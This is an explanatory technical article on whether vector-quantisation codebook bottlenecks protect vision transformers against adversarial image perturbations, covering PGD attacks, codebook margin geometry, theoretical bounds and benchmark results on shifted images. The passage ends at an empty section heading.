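# Codebook bottlenecks as a defence against adversarial perturbations in vision transformers

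## What adversarial perturbations, vision transformers and codebooks are

A codebook bottleneck is a neural network layer that replaces each continuous feature vector with the nearest entry, or code, in a finite list of vectors called the codebook. Researchers developed these layers mainly to compress and generate images. Several groups have since put them in front of or inside image classifiers, hoping that the classifiers will ignore small changes to their input, including changes chosen by an attacker. Much of that work concerns vision transformers, which process images using the network design that also underlies language models.

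### From image to prediction

*An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) introduced the vision transformer, or ViT. The model cuts an image of H × W pixels into N = HW/P² square patches of P × P pixels. With 224 × 224 pixels and 16 × 16 patches, a common choice, N is 196. Each patch then holds 16 × 16 × 3 = 768 numbers, because every pixel has three colour values. The model multiplies these numbers by a learned matrix to get a vector of fixed length, the patch embedding. It then adds a learned vector, the class token, to the front of the sequence. Finally, it adds a learned position embedding to every vector, because nothing else in the input shows where each patch was in the image.

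The resulting 197 vectors go through a stack of layers, 12 in ViT-Base. Each layer has a self-attention step, in which every position takes a weighted average over all positions, with weights that depend on the content of the vectors. A small two-layer network then processes each position separately. After the last layer, a classification head computes one score per class from the class token's vector, and the model predicts the class with the highest score.

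A plain vision transformer (ViT) first multiplies the pixels of each patch by a matrix to get an embedding. This step is linear, so if an attacker adds a change to the pixels of one patch, the embedding shifts by that change times the matrix. Halving the change halves the shift but doesn't remove it. The ViT therefore has no threshold at its input below which changes have no effect, and self-attention can carry a shift in one patch to every other position.

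### Adversarial perturbations

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an image that an attacker has chosen in order to make a model wrong. The usual formulation comes from Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. Write L(θ, x, y) for the loss, a number that measures how badly a model with parameters θ does on an image x whose true class is y. The attacker looks for the change δ that solves

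max L(θ, x + δ, y), over all δ in S,

where S is the set of changes the attacker may make. Normally S contains every δ whose size is at most ε, the perturbation budget.

Two definitions of the size of δ are common. Under the ℓ∞ norm, it is the largest change to any single pixel value, so a budget of 4/255 lets the attacker change every colour value in the image by up to four of the 255 steps in an ordinary image file. Under the ℓ2 norm, it is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, so the attacker can concentrate the change in a few pixels or spread it over all of them. Comparing the two kinds of budget takes a calculation. A 224 × 224 colour image has 150,528 values. Changing each of them by 4/255 gives an ℓ2 size of about 6.1, while an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, spread evenly, changes each value by about a third of one step.

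Nobody can solve this maximisation exactly for a deep network, so attackers climb towards a solution. The standard method is projected gradient descent, or PGD. One ℓ∞ step is

x(t+1) = Π [ x(t) + α · sign(∇L) ],

where α is the step size, ∇L is the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, and Π is the projection back into the allowed set. Suppose ε is 4/255 and α is 1/255. One pixel's red value started at 100/255, and earlier steps have taken it to 104/255. The attacker runs the model on the current image and works backwards from the loss to the pixels, which shows for every value whether raising it would raise or lower the loss. If raising this red value would raise the loss, the step adds 1/255 and the value becomes 105/255. That is over budget, so the projection sets it back to 104/255. With the opposite sign, the value would have dropped to 103/255 and stayed there. All 150,528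 values move in this way at once, and then the attacker computes a fresh gradient and repeats. The ℓ2 version follows the gradient's direction instead of its signs, and shortens δ whenever it grows too long.

Mądry and colleagues gave a reason to trust PGD as a test of robustness. They restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of a few test images, and the final losses clustered tightly with no outliers. They conjectured that an attacker using only gradients won't find perturbations with much higher loss than PGD finds. That argument relies on the gradient being informative. A nearest-code lookup makes it less so, and attackers therefore have to adapt their methods to codebook models.

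NIST (2025), the US standards institute, also classifies attacks on machine learning by how much the attacker knows. White-box attackers have full knowledge of the system, including its training data and architecture. NIST counts adaptive attacks, which exploit knowledge of the defence, as white-box. Black-box attackers know little or nothing about the system, though they may be able to query it and see its answers. Gray-box attackers fall in between, and some build a substitute model in the hope that perturbations made for it will also work on the target. Black-box attacks are more practical, but white-box attacks test the worst case, so a defence claimed to work against worst-case perturbations has to withstand them.

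Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a model still classifies correctly under a stated attack at a stated budget. It is an upper bound on the model's true robustness at that budget, since a better attack can only lower it. Croce and Hein built AutoAttack to make scores harder to inflate, and describe it in *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020). AutoAttack combines two versions of PGD that set their own step sizes (APGD) with two other kinds of attack, one of which, Square Attack, needs no gradients. An image counts as correct only if the model gets it right under all four attacks. Current practice is similar. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) reports three accuracies for each of its models on ImageNet, the standard collection of photographs in 1,000 categories: on clean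 images, under 100 steps of PGD, and under AutoAttack.

The best-established defence is adversarial training. Mądry and colleagues built the attack into the training objective, so that training minimises the loss on the worst change found for each image. In practice, the training program runs a short attack on each batch and updates the model on the perturbed images. Each model in the 2026 paper was trained against three PGD steps at 4/255. The method works but needs more computation, because every attack step adds a forward and backward pass through the network. Liu, Dong and colleagues tested 55 ImageNet models in *A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models* (2023). An adversarially trained Swin transformer, a hierarchical ViT variant, kept more than 60% accuracy at 4/255, which is a useful baseline for codebook defences.

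Two papers from 2021 disagree on whether ViTs are inherently more robust than convolutional networks. Aldahdooh, Hamidouche and Déforges (2021), in *Reveal of Vision Transformers Robustness against Adversarial Attacks*, attacked 1,000 ImageNet images, using ℓ∞ budgets between 1/255 and 4/255 for AutoAttack, and found ViTs more robust. *On the Robustness of Vision Transformers to Adversarial Examples* (2021) reports that individual ViTs are just as vulnerable to white-box attacks. Liu and colleagues attribute such conflicts to the different budgets the studies used, and recommend plotting accuracy over a range of budgets. Robust accuracy measured at only one small budget can overstate how robust a ViT is, with or without a codebook.

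### Three meanings of "robustness"

The word covers three properties in this literature, and a good deal of confusion about codebooks comes from sliding between them.

Corruption robustness is accuracy on images degraded by noise, blur, fog or compression that isn't chosen to fool the model. The usual test is ImageNet-C, which has 15 kinds of corruption at five severities and was introduced in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019). Robustness to distribution shift is accuracy on images that differ from the training images in ways no attacker chose, such as sketches, paintings or photographs from odd angles. These two categories overlap. *An Investigation of Visual Foundation Models Robustness* (2025) counts weather and poor image quality as distribution shift, and many papers also classify ImageNet-C that way. Adversarial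 robustness is accuracy under the most damaging change allowed within a set limit.

ImageNet-A consists of unmodified photographs that an ordinary convolutional network misclassified, although it is known as a "natural adversarial" dataset. Nobody optimised the pixels to cause those errors, so a good score on it is not evidence of resistance to PGD attacks.

Success against random noise doesn't carry over to attacks, mostly because of geometry. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, showed that when the boundary between two classes is nearly flat, noise in a random direction has to be about √d times longer than the worst-case change to alter the prediction, where d is the number of input values. For a 224 × 224 colour image, √d is about 388. The gap arises because, in a space with that many dimensions, a random direction is almost perpendicular to the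 direction that leads straight to the boundary.

Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, give the example of a linear classifier on tiny images with 3,072 values. Adding Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to each value typically moves an image a distance of 5.54. If the classifier gets 99% of the noisy copies right, there is still an error only 0.23 from the original. Their formula calculates the distance to the nearest error by multiplying the noise's standard deviation by the number of standard deviations that the error rate corresponds to in a normal distribution. For the nearest error to be at a distance of 1, the classifier could fail on only about one noisy copy in 10²³, which no test could check. When they measured real networks, the distances for most test images were close to the linear prediction.

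Ford and colleagues are more hopeful, and argue from the same link that the two kinds of robustness should improve together. In their experiments, adversarial training also helped against noise. They suggest testing new defences on noise, because a defence that looks strong against PGD but doesn't help against noise has probably just made the gradients useless. Passing this test doesn't show that a defence resists attacks. Hendrycks and Dietterich found that a defence attackers had already bypassed still gave substantial robustness to common perturbations. *Suppress and Diversify* (2026) describes adversarial perturbations as high-dimensional noise without meaning, whereas fog and blur have a structure that extends over the whole image.

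Adversarial robustness is even more loosely connected to robustness under distribution shift. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) evaluated 204 ImageNet models in 213 test conditions in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*. They found that robustness to artificial changes, including corruptions and adversarial examples, transfers little or not at all to shifts that arise naturally between datasets. Because more accurate models do better on nearly every shifted test set, they measure effective robustness by subtracting the accuracy expected from a model's clean score. They count a gain as real only if both effective robustness and plain accuracy on the shifted images improve. Adversarially trained models failed to improve on both measures on sets of similar video frames. On one set they scored 6.7 points above expectation on average, but the adversarially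 trained versions of one common network were 8.5 points less accurate than the ordinary version.

Liu and colleagues found that training against attacks lowered accuracy on most of their distribution-shift datasets. *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness* (2026) treats a trade-off between robustness to attacks and robustness to shift as the conventional picture, but also identifies regimes in which adversarial perturbations improve robustness to shift. Evidence that a model handles sketches or fog therefore doesn't establish that it resists attacks, or vice versa.

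### Codebooks

Describing images with a fixed vocabulary predates deep learning. Mao, Jiang and colleagues (2021) note in *Discrete Representations Strengthen Vision Transformer Robustness* that bag-of-visual-words models in the early 2000s matched pieces of an image to entries in a list of "visual words".

The modern version is the VQ-VAE, from van den Oord, Vinyals and Kavukcuoglu (2017), in *Neural Discrete Representation Learning*. VQ stands for vector quantisation, which means replacing a vector with its nearest code. An encoder network turns the image into a grid of vectors, the pre-quantisation embeddings. For each embedding h, the lookup measures the distance to all K codes in the codebook and picks the closest:

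k = argmin ‖h − eⱼ‖₂, over j = 1, …, K.

The code eₖ then replaces h. The index k, or the code itself once it enters another model, is a discrete token. A decoder network rebuilds the image from the grid of codes. On ImageNet, van den Oord and colleagues compressed 128 × 128 images into 32 × 32 grids of tokens with K = 512. Each token takes nine bits, so the compressed image is about forty times smaller than the original, and the rebuilt images look only slightly blurrier.

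Training hits a snag at the lookup. Move h a tiny bit and the nearest code usually stays the same, so the derivative is zero almost everywhere and the encoder would learn nothing. Van den Oord and colleagues get round this with the straight-through gradient. On the forward pass the lookup runs as normal, and on the backward pass the training program copies the gradient at the decoder's input directly to the encoder's output, as if the lookup were the identity function. *Variable-rate discrete representation learning* (2021) notes that the resulting gradients are biased but effective all the same. (Attackers can use the same trick.)

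The shortcut skips over the codes, so they need a training signal of their own. The full objective has three terms:

reconstruction error + ‖sg[h] − eₖ‖² + β‖h − sg[eₖ]‖².

The operator sg ("stop gradient") marks a quantity that the training step treats as a constant. The reconstruction error trains the encoder and decoder. The middle term, the codebook loss, pulls the chosen code towards the embedding. The last term, the commitment loss, pulls the embedding towards its code and stops the encoder's outputs from growing without limit. Van den Oord and colleagues set β to 0.25 and found that results varied little for values between 0.1 and 2.0.

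Many later systems build on the VQ-GAN, which Esser, Rombach and Ommer introduced in *Taming Transformers for High-Resolution Image Synthesis* (2020). It keeps the VQ-VAE's lookup, codebook and commitment losses, and straight-through gradient. It replaces the pixel-by-pixel reconstruction error with a perceptual loss, which compares images by the features that another network extracts from them. It also adds a discriminator, a network that learns to tell patches of real images from patches of rebuilt ones, so the decoder has to produce convincing detail. Esser and colleagues usually used 1,024 codes and 16 × 16 tokens per image. An encoder and codebook of this type form a discrete image tokenizer. Neither the VQ-VAE nor the VQ-GAN objective has a term that rewards the encoder for giving an image and a slightly altered copy the same tokens.

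A tokenizer can be placed in front of a ViT so that the ViT receives only tokens. A small change to the image then shifts the pre-quantisation embeddings a little. If every embedding still has the same nearest code, the tokens are the same as for the clean image, and the ViT computes the same class scores, however fragile its layers would be if the change had reached them. This is what Mao and colleagues mean when they write that discrete tokens "are invariant under small perturbations". The invariance fails if any embedding switches to a different code, and *On the Adversarial Robustness of Discrete Image Tokenizers* (Bhagwatkar, Rish and colleagues, 2026) points out that an embedding close to the border between two codes can switch after a very small shift.

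## What a nearest-code lookup does to a small change in the input

There is an exact formula for how far an embedding lies from the edge of its cell. Let h be the embedding, a its nearest code and b any other code. The lookup returns a as long as

‖h − a‖² < ‖h − b‖².

Multiply out both sides and ‖h‖² cancels, which leaves a condition that is linear in h. The border between the two codes is therefore flat: a plane that cuts the line from a to b at its midpoint, at right angles. If h moves a distance t straight towards that plane, the gap ‖h − b‖² − ‖h − a‖² falls by 2t‖a − b‖. It reaches zero at

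t = (‖h − b‖² − ‖h − a‖²) / (2‖a − b‖),

which is the distance from h to its border with b. The margin is the smallest of these distances over all the rival codes. Any shift shorter than the margin, in whatever direction, leaves the token as it was. *Few Bits, One Law* (2026), a paper on storing neural networks in very few bits, proves this by showing that a ball around h with the margin as its radius fits inside the cell. (Cells of this kind are also known as Voronoi cells, and *Distributional Matching for Vector Quantization* (2026) notes that finding the nearest code is the same operation as finding the cell that contains h.)

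If a plane contains two codes, a = (0, 0) and b = (2, 0), and an embedding h = (0.6, 0), the squared distances from h are 0.36 to a and 1.96 to b. The codes are 2 apart, so the margin is (1.96 − 0.36) / 4 = 0.4, which is the distance from h to the border between them, the vertical line through 1. A third code, c = (0.6, 1.3), is 1.3 from h, nearer than b at 1.4, but its border with a is about 0.46 away. The margin is therefore still 0.4, so calculating it requires checking every other code, not just the second-nearest.

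With c left out again, shifting h right by 0.39, to 0.99, leaves the output at (0, 0). Shifting it by 0.41, to 1.01, moves the output to (2, 0), a change of 2, which is about five times the shift. Without a codebook, the next layer would have received shifts of 0.39 and 0.41. The amplification has no upper limit, because embeddings can lie arbitrarily close to a border. An embedding that starts at 0.99, for example, needs to move only 0.02 to change the output by 2.

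*Defensive Quantization* (2019) describes the same behaviour in networks that round their internal values to a few bits. Rounding improves robustness when the noise reaching it is small, but reduces it once earlier layers have amplified the noise. A codebook's effect on an attack therefore depends heavily on the encoder in front of it.

### From pixels to embeddings

Attackers change pixels, but the margin is a distance between embeddings. Suppose the encoder has Lipschitz constant L, meaning that two images a distance d apart have embeddings at most L·d apart. An ℓ2 change to the image smaller than margin/L then moves the embedding by less than the margin and can't flip the token. In the example, if L = 10, any change smaller than 0.4/10 = 0.04 is safe.

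In *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training*, Khan, Gehring and Paaßen (2026) prove the corresponding theorem for classifiers that assign an embedding the class of the nearest of a few stored prototypes. They call the result "somewhat trivial", and the proof takes two lines, but it shows why L has to be controlled. An unconstrained network can turn an arbitrarily small change in the image into an arbitrarily large change in the embedding, so a wide margin between embeddings does not guarantee robustness to changes in the pixels.

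A normal attack budget lets each value in the image change by 2/255. A 256 × 256 colour image has 196,608 values, so this allows an ℓ2 change of √196,608 × 2/255, or about 3.5, which is some 87 times the safe change of 0.04. For the guarantee to cover that budget with a margin of 0.4, L would have to be at most 0.115, so the encoder would have to shrink every change almost ninefold.

The comparison is a little unfair to encoders that compute each token from a single patch. A 16 × 16 patch has only 768 values, and changing each by 2/255 gives an ℓ2 change of 0.22, which is still more than five times the safe change. The ℓ∞ limit applies to each value separately, so the attacker can also change every patch by the full 2/255 at once.

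A change larger than the safe size may not flip a token. L measures how much the encoder stretches a change in its most sensitive direction, and a random change of the same length will mostly point elsewhere. Attackers, however, use gradients to look for the directions the encoder stretches most.

Khan and colleagues explain that training the encoder to have a very small L helps less than it seems to, because a smaller L also pulls all the embeddings closer together, which shrinks the margins. If L is zero, every image has the same embedding and the model is useless. Margins also depend on the scale of the embeddings. Doubling every embedding and every code doubles both the margins and L, so the safe change to the image stays the same. Wide margins are therefore very weak evidence of robustness when a paper reports nothing about the encoder.

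Calculating L exactly is intractable even for two-layer networks, so Khan and colleagues instead add Gaussian noise to each training image and penalise the encoder whenever the embedding moves further than a target L allows. On MNIST, which contains small images of handwritten digits, this training combined with a prototype classifier kept about 52.9% accuracy under PGD at a budget of 0.20, while the accuracy of every model without the constraint collapsed. This is evidence that controlling the encoder matters, but it doesn't certify robustness, because the penalty checks only random directions around training images, and Khan and colleagues accept that the true L will be higher than the target.

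The distance to the border also depends on the norm that limits the attacker. *Provably Adversarially Robust Nearest Prototype Classifiers* (Voráček and Hein, 2022) derives this distance for different norms when the input is compared directly with the prototypes. For an ℓ∞ attacker, the denominator becomes twice the sum of the absolute differences between a and b. Two codes that differ slightly in many coordinates are therefore easier for that attacker to confuse than two codes at the same Euclidean distance that differ in only a few.

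A model reads a sequence of tokens, and the sequence stays the same only if every embedding stays inside its cell. *Few Bits, One Law* shows that if no embedding moves further than r, the probability of a flip is at most the probability that an embedding has a margin of r or less. If 1% of embeddings are that close to an edge and positions are independent, a sequence of 128 tokens has a 72% chance of containing at least one of them.

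High-dimensional cells also have most of their volume near the edge. A 16-dimensional cell shrunk towards its code to 90% of its width keeps only 0.9¹⁶, or about 19%, of its volume. Real embeddings aren't spread evenly through their cells, and the commitment loss pulls them towards the code, where the margin is half the distance to the nearest other code. But that loss acts on the clean training images and does not limit L.

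A flip to another code needn't be harmful, since neighbouring codes often stand for similar content. *ClusterMark* (2025) relies on this to watermark generated images. Small changes to an image can alter a large fraction of its VQ-VAE tokens, which ruins a watermark that depends on the exact tokens. The method therefore treats each group of codes with similar vectors as a unit, assuming that perturbed images mostly get similar codes. Adversarial changes can be far more harmful, although Bhagwatkar and colleagues found that even failed attacks on ordinary tokenizers could change nearly all of an image's tokens.

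### Why compression alone does not protect

A codebook throws away a large amount of information, and a common intuition is that a small perturbation can't survive the loss. For example, a tokenizer that turns a 256 × 256 colour image into 128 tokens from a codebook of 8,192 codes uses log₂ 8,192 = 13 bits per token, or 1,664 bits in total. *A Unified Rate-Distortion Perspective on Vector, Product, and Scalar Quantization* (2026) uses the term "rate" for this budget, which is set by the number of tokens and the size of the codebook. The raw image takes 196,608 × 8 bits, or about 1.57 million, which is 945 times as much.

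Even 1,664 bits allow 2¹⁶⁶⁴ different sequences, a number with about 500 digits. The attacker needs only one image within the perturbation budget whose sequence makes the model give a wrong answer. Counting bits shows that, on average, a huge number of images share each sequence, but not whether those images are close to each other.

A bottleneck that passes few bits can still be sensitive to small changes in the input. A cryptographic hash function reduces any image to perhaps 256 bits, far fewer than the tokenizer keeps, but is designed so that changing one pixel changes about half of those bits. An ordinary ImageNet classifier's final answer is one of 1,000 classes, which is less than 10 bits, and attackers change it easily.

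Information bottleneck models learn a compressed representation of the input that still predicts the label, and several studies reported that they resisted attacks, in some cases better than adversarially trained models. *A Closer Look at the Adversarial Robustness of Information Bottleneck Models* (2021) tested such models with a more varied set of white-box ℓ∞ attacks and concluded that the bottleneck alone is not a strong defence. The earlier results had probably benefited from gradient masking. Those models didn't use codebooks, so the finding doesn't settle whether vector quantisation is a strong defence, but it weakens the general argument that compression provides robustness. A token's protection depends on the ratio of its margin to the encoder's stretch, which can differ greatly between two tokenizers with the same bit count.

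### What the theory of discrete communication proves

A theoretical result in *Discrete-Valued Neural Communication* (Liu, Lamb and colleagues, 2021) seems stronger. The paper studies networks whose parts, such as the positions of a transformer, send vectors to one another. Before a vector is passed on, the method cuts it into G segments and looks up each one separately in a codebook of K codes, so the combined output can take K^G values. The paper proves that this removes a noise term from a bound on the network's error.

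Their first theorem covers the network with the codebook. It assumes that the codebook is fixed, and that n vectors come independently from a single distribution. It also takes a function φ, for instance the loss that the rest of the network computes, whose size never exceeds α. For each possible output of the lookup, the theorem compares the contribution that vectors with this output make to the average of φ in the sample with their contribution over the whole distribution. With probability at least 1 − δ, the two differ by no more than

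α √[(G ln K + ln(2/δ)) / 2n],

for all the outputs at once.

The second theorem covers the same network without a codebook. The theorem also assumes that the vectors have length at most R and that φ satisfies a local Lipschitz condition, meaning that within a small region it changes by at most ς times the distance moved. In the bound, m ln(4√(nm)) replaces G ln K, where m is the number of dimensions. The bound also gains a term of up to ςR/√n, which Liu, Lamb and colleagues interpret as the error due to noise.

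Liu, Lamb and colleagues illustrate the difference with G = 15 and K = 30 against a continuous vector with around 100,000 dimensions. With 10,000 samples and 95% confidence, the first bound is about 0.05α. The second is more than 7α even before adding the noise term, which makes it uninformative, because two averages of a quantity no larger than α can't differ by more than 2α.

The proof shows why the noise term disappears with a codebook. Both theorems divide the space of vectors into regions and split the error into two parts. The first is the error in estimating how often a vector falls in each region, which a standard inequality for repeated independent draws controls. The second is how much φ varies inside a region. With a codebook, a region is the set of vectors that the lookup sends to the same output, so the rest of the network receives an identical vector for all of them and the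 variation is exactly zero. Without a codebook, vectors in the same region remain different, so φ can vary between them, and the Lipschitz condition is needed to limit that variation.

The theorem bounds an average over vectors drawn from one distribution. A PGD attacker doesn't sample from that distribution, but uses a particular image and the trained model to choose a change that moves embeddings into other cells, where the theorem puts no limit on what φ does. The bound also doesn't depend on the margin, so it would hold even if every embedding were so close to a cell border that a tiny attack would change every code. "Noise" in the theorem means variation within a cell, which doesn't include the moves between cells that a successful attack causes.

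The result also depends heavily on the assumption of a fixed codebook, but real systems learn the codebook and the encoder from the same data. Liu, Lamb and colleagues treat that case in an appendix, for problems with two possible labels. The noise term still vanishes, but the bound now depends on K^G, whereas the bound in the first theorem depended on its logarithm. With G = 15 and K = 30, K^G is about 10²², so the bound gives no useful guarantee for any feasible data set.

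The experiments concern generalisation, and discretisation improved it. On a visual reasoning task, a transformer correctly answered 76% of questions about the relation between two objects. Accuracy rose to 88% when the last two layers discretised the results of attention with eight segments per vector. With a single segment, accuracy was 80.5% and varied much more between runs.

### A test with Gaussian noise

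*Discrete Key-Value Bottleneck* (Träuble, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) directly tests a codebook model against noise. The model is meant to learn new classes one after another without forgetting the old ones. A frozen pretrained encoder produces an embedding, and fixed random matrices project it down to 256 short vectors. Each vector goes to its own codebook of 4,096 key-value pairs, where the lookup finds the nearest key and returns its value. The model averages the 256 values to get its class scores.

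Gaussian noise added to either the pixels or the embeddings hardly changed performance until the noise level passed 0.1, at which point the images were nearly unrecognisable to a person. The tests covered several encoders and noise strengths spanning three orders of magnitude.

The result fits the geometry, since small random shifts mostly stay within the margins. Averaging also helps, because one flipped key changes only one of 256 values and so barely moves the class scores. It is harder to tell how much the codebooks contribute, because Träuble and colleagues describe no control in which the same encoders face the same noise without the bottleneck, and large pretrained encoders often tolerate a good deal of noise on their own.

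The test also doesn't support any conclusion about attacks. If the noise level refers to pixel values between 0 and 1, 0.1 is the noise level in Ford and colleagues' linear example, where the nearest error was 0.23 away. An attacker who can change each pixel by 2/255 can move the input about fifteen times that distance.

Träuble and colleagues also have a theorem about changes to the input. Its term for the effect of the change is zero if every changed input keeps the same key as the original, but a defence would need to prove that the keys stay the same. Their explanation of why random projections help is more informative. A 14-dimensional projection of a 2,048-dimensional embedding discards nearly all directions, so a shift along one of the discarded directions can't affect that codebook. But 256 such projections have 3,584 dimensions in total, more than the embedding has, so a shift in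 any direction will almost certainly change at least one of them.

### Codebook size and other quantisers

Adding a code to the codebook can only reduce the margin of an embedding that keeps its old code, because the new code may bring a border closer. Crossing a border usually matters less, though, because neighbouring codes are closer together and the output jumps by a smaller amount. With very many codes, the lookup is close to the identity function and passes small shifts through almost unchanged. With a single code, every margin is infinite, so no perturbation can change the output, but the tokens carry no information. Training sometimes ends up near this extreme by accident. *Distributional Matching for Vector Quantization* describes this as codebook collapse, where in the worst case all the embeddings fall into one cell.

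A bottleneck can gain capacity without a larger codebook. Liu, Lamb and colleagues (2022), in *Adaptive Discrete Communication Bottlenecks with Dynamic Vector Quantization*, measure how tight a bottleneck is by G ln K, the quantity from the 2021 bound. A looser bottleneck lets the model fit its training data better but weakens the guarantee on new data. Since the best setting differs between inputs, their model chooses a bottleneck for each input from a pool and is penalised for choosing a loose one. Their theory, like that of the 2021 paper, concerns the average error on new data, so it doesn't show which setting is best against an attacker.

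Multi-codebook quantisation is the segment-by-segment lookup from the 2021 paper. The segments may share a codebook or each have their own. The margin of the whole vector is the smallest of the segments' margins, because an attacker can put the entire shift into one segment. Suppose each coordinate of a two-dimensional embedding has its own lookup with the codes 0 and 2. At (0.6, 0.9), the first coordinate is 0.4 from its border and the second is 0.1 away, so the margin is 0.1. Flipping the second coordinate's code changes only the second half of the output. If all G segments have the same margin, flipping all of them takes a shift √G times as long as flipping one.

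Residual quantisation applies several codebooks in sequence. The first lookup picks the nearest code, each later lookup quantises what is left after subtracting the codes already chosen, and the output is the sum of the chosen codes. For example, an embedding at 0.6 on a line with the codes 0 and 2 is 0.4 from the border at 1, and crossing that border changes the output by 2. With a second codebook containing −0.75, −0.25, 0.25 and 0.75, the first lookup still returns 0, and the second quantises the remainder of 0.6 to 0.75. The nearest border is now at 0.5, so the margin drops to 0.1, and the largest jump in the output drops to 0.5.

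Near the old border, an embedding at 0.98 gets the codes 0 and 0.75, and one at 1.02 gets 2 and −0.75. Both tokens change, but the sum of the codes only moves from 0.75 to 1.25. The change is therefore modest for a model that reads the summed vectors, whereas a model that reads the token indices gets two completely different symbols.

Finite scalar quantisation (FSQ) has no learned codebook. The encoder outputs a few numbers, and the quantiser squeezes each into a fixed range and rounds it to the nearest of a few evenly spaced levels. The codebook is the set of all combinations of levels, so four coordinates with 8, 5, 5 and 5 levels give 1,000 codes. Every cell is a box, and the margin is the smallest distance from any coordinate to a rounding threshold. With levels one unit apart, a coordinate inside the range is at most 0.5 from a threshold, and crossing one changes that coordinate's output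 by exactly 1. The irregular cells of a learned codebook can leave some embeddings with far more room and others with far less. FSQ's even spacing prevents large jumps, and large margins inside the range, but L matters as much as before because the encoder can still learn to place different images on either side of a threshold.

Researchers usually compare these quantisers by how faithfully the decoder rebuilds the image or by quantisation error. Wide margins don't in themselves improve either score, and a finer quantiser that does better on both will tend to have narrower margins. Bhagwatkar and colleagues list the choice between VQ and FSQ, the codebook size and the number of feature dimensions as open questions for robustness.

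## Adding discrete tokens to a vision transformer's input

The claim that codebooks make vision transformers more robust comes from *Discrete Representations Strengthen Vision Transformer Robustness*, in which Mao, Jiang and colleagues changed only a ViT's input layer. They were concerned with texture rather than adversarial attacks. They found that ViTs trained on ImageNet rely heavily on local texture and make too little use of shape, so they perform worse on images such as sketches that keep an object's shape but lose its texture. Discrete tokens carry less local detail, so a ViT that reads them should have to rely more on how the parts of the image fit together.

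### The design

The first stage of training trains a VQ-GAN on the ImageNet training images, with a codebook of 1,024 codes, each a vector of 256 numbers. The second freezes the VQ-GAN's encoder and trains the ViT as a classifier. For each 16 × 16 patch, the ViT receives the chosen code's vector and a pixel embedding like an ordinary ViT's but much shorter, with only 32 numbers. The model concatenates the two into a vector of 288 numbers, changes its length, and passes it through the transformer layers as usual.

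Classifier training also adjusts the vectors that represent the codes in the ViT's input, but not the encoder, because the program stops the gradient there. Mao, Jiang and colleagues also trained a discrete-only version, which has no pixel embedding.

Choosing one of 1,024 codes takes 10 bits, while the raw patch takes 768 × 8 = 6,144 bits, so a single token can't record much about the fur or brushstrokes in its patch. This loss of detail is intended.

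### Gains on shifted images

The table gives the results for ViT-B. ImageNet-Rendition contains cartoons, graphics and other artistic versions of ImageNet objects, and Stylized-ImageNet uses style transfer to destroy the texture of photographs while keeping the shapes. The last column is the error on ImageNet-C, where lower is better. The error on each kind of corruption is divided by that of an older reference network, and the results are then averaged. The other columns are accuracies in per cent.

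| Model | Rendition | Sketch | Stylized | ImageNet-A | Corruption error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 38.15 | 28.60 | 10.39 | 16.92 | 53.51 |
| Discrete tokens only | 48.82 | 39.10 | 22.19 | 14.77 | 55.21 |
| Discrete tokens and pixel embedding | 44.77 | 34.59 | 19.38 | 17.20 | 46.22 |

The discrete-only model gained 10 to 12 points on each of the three datasets that change an object's surface. ImageNet accuracy stayed about the same, so better ordinary accuracy can't explain these gains.

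Mao, Jiang and colleagues ran several tests to find out where the gains came from. They measured shape bias using images whose shape and texture belong to different classes, such as a cat's outline filled with elephant skin. The models with discrete tokens followed the shape more often than the ordinary ViT did. They also removed the position embeddings. The ordinary ViT lost little accuracy, but the model with discrete tokens lost a lot, which is consistent with it relying on how patches are arranged. Finally, they fed the ViT the encoder's continuous output in place of the codes. The discrete version did better on the shifted images, so the lookup itself seems to add to any benefit from the extra encoder.

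Discrete tokens alone didn't help on every benchmark. The discrete-only model scored about 2 points worse than the ordinary ViT on ImageNet-A, and its corruption error was slightly higher. Mao, Jiang and colleagues decoded the tokens back into images to see what they had kept, and found that text, human faces, parallel lines and small objects came out badly. They note that objects in ImageNet-A are much smaller than in ImageNet, which probably explains at least part of the lower score there. Losing small details can also help, for example when the model has to recognise a tyre without relying on the maker's logo.

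Adding the pixel embedding back fixed both weaknesses and cut the corruption error to 46.22, but lowered scores by 3 to 5 points on the three surface-changing datasets. A pixel embedding of length 32 worked best. With longer ones, the learned filters captured more high-frequency detail.

### A re-run, and a comparison without a codebook

*Pyramid Adversarial Training Improves ViT Performance* (Herrmann, Sargent and colleagues, 2022) trained the model again and got mostly smaller gains. The two papers share a co-author, Lu Jiang, so the re-run isn't fully independent. The re-run probably used the design with the pixel embedding, since it scored above the baseline on ImageNet-A. Herrmann and colleagues also trained both kinds of model on a mixture of clean images and images perturbed by five PGD steps at 4/255.

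| Model (re-run) | Rendition | Sketch | Stylized | ImageNet-A | Corruption error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 38.24 | 29.08 | 11.02 | 17.48 | 52.46 |
| With discrete tokens | 41.70 | 31.13 | 15.08 | 18.12 | 49.43 |
| ViT-B, PGD images in training | 45.39 | 34.40 | 18.28 | 19.15 | 47.68 |
| With discrete tokens, PGD images in training | 48.00 | 37.42 | 22.34 | 16.88 | 48.93 |

Adding discrete tokens improved results on all five datasets in the re-run. The gain on ImageNet-A was under one point in both papers, and the other four gains were roughly a third to a half as large as in the original. A plain ViT-B trained with PGD images did better than the codebook model on all five datasets. Using both methods together gave the best results on renditions, sketches and stylized images, but was worse than PGD training alone on ImageNet-A and corruptions.

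Herrmann and colleagues also tried a stronger version that perturbs single pixels, 16 × 16 blocks and 32 × 32 blocks at once. After this training, discrete tokens added almost nothing on the three surface-changing datasets and again worsened results on ImageNet-A and corrupted images. Training alone can therefore provide some of the codebook's benefit. They used the PGD images as data augmentation and explicitly left adversarial robustness out of their paper.

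### Are the tokens really invariant?

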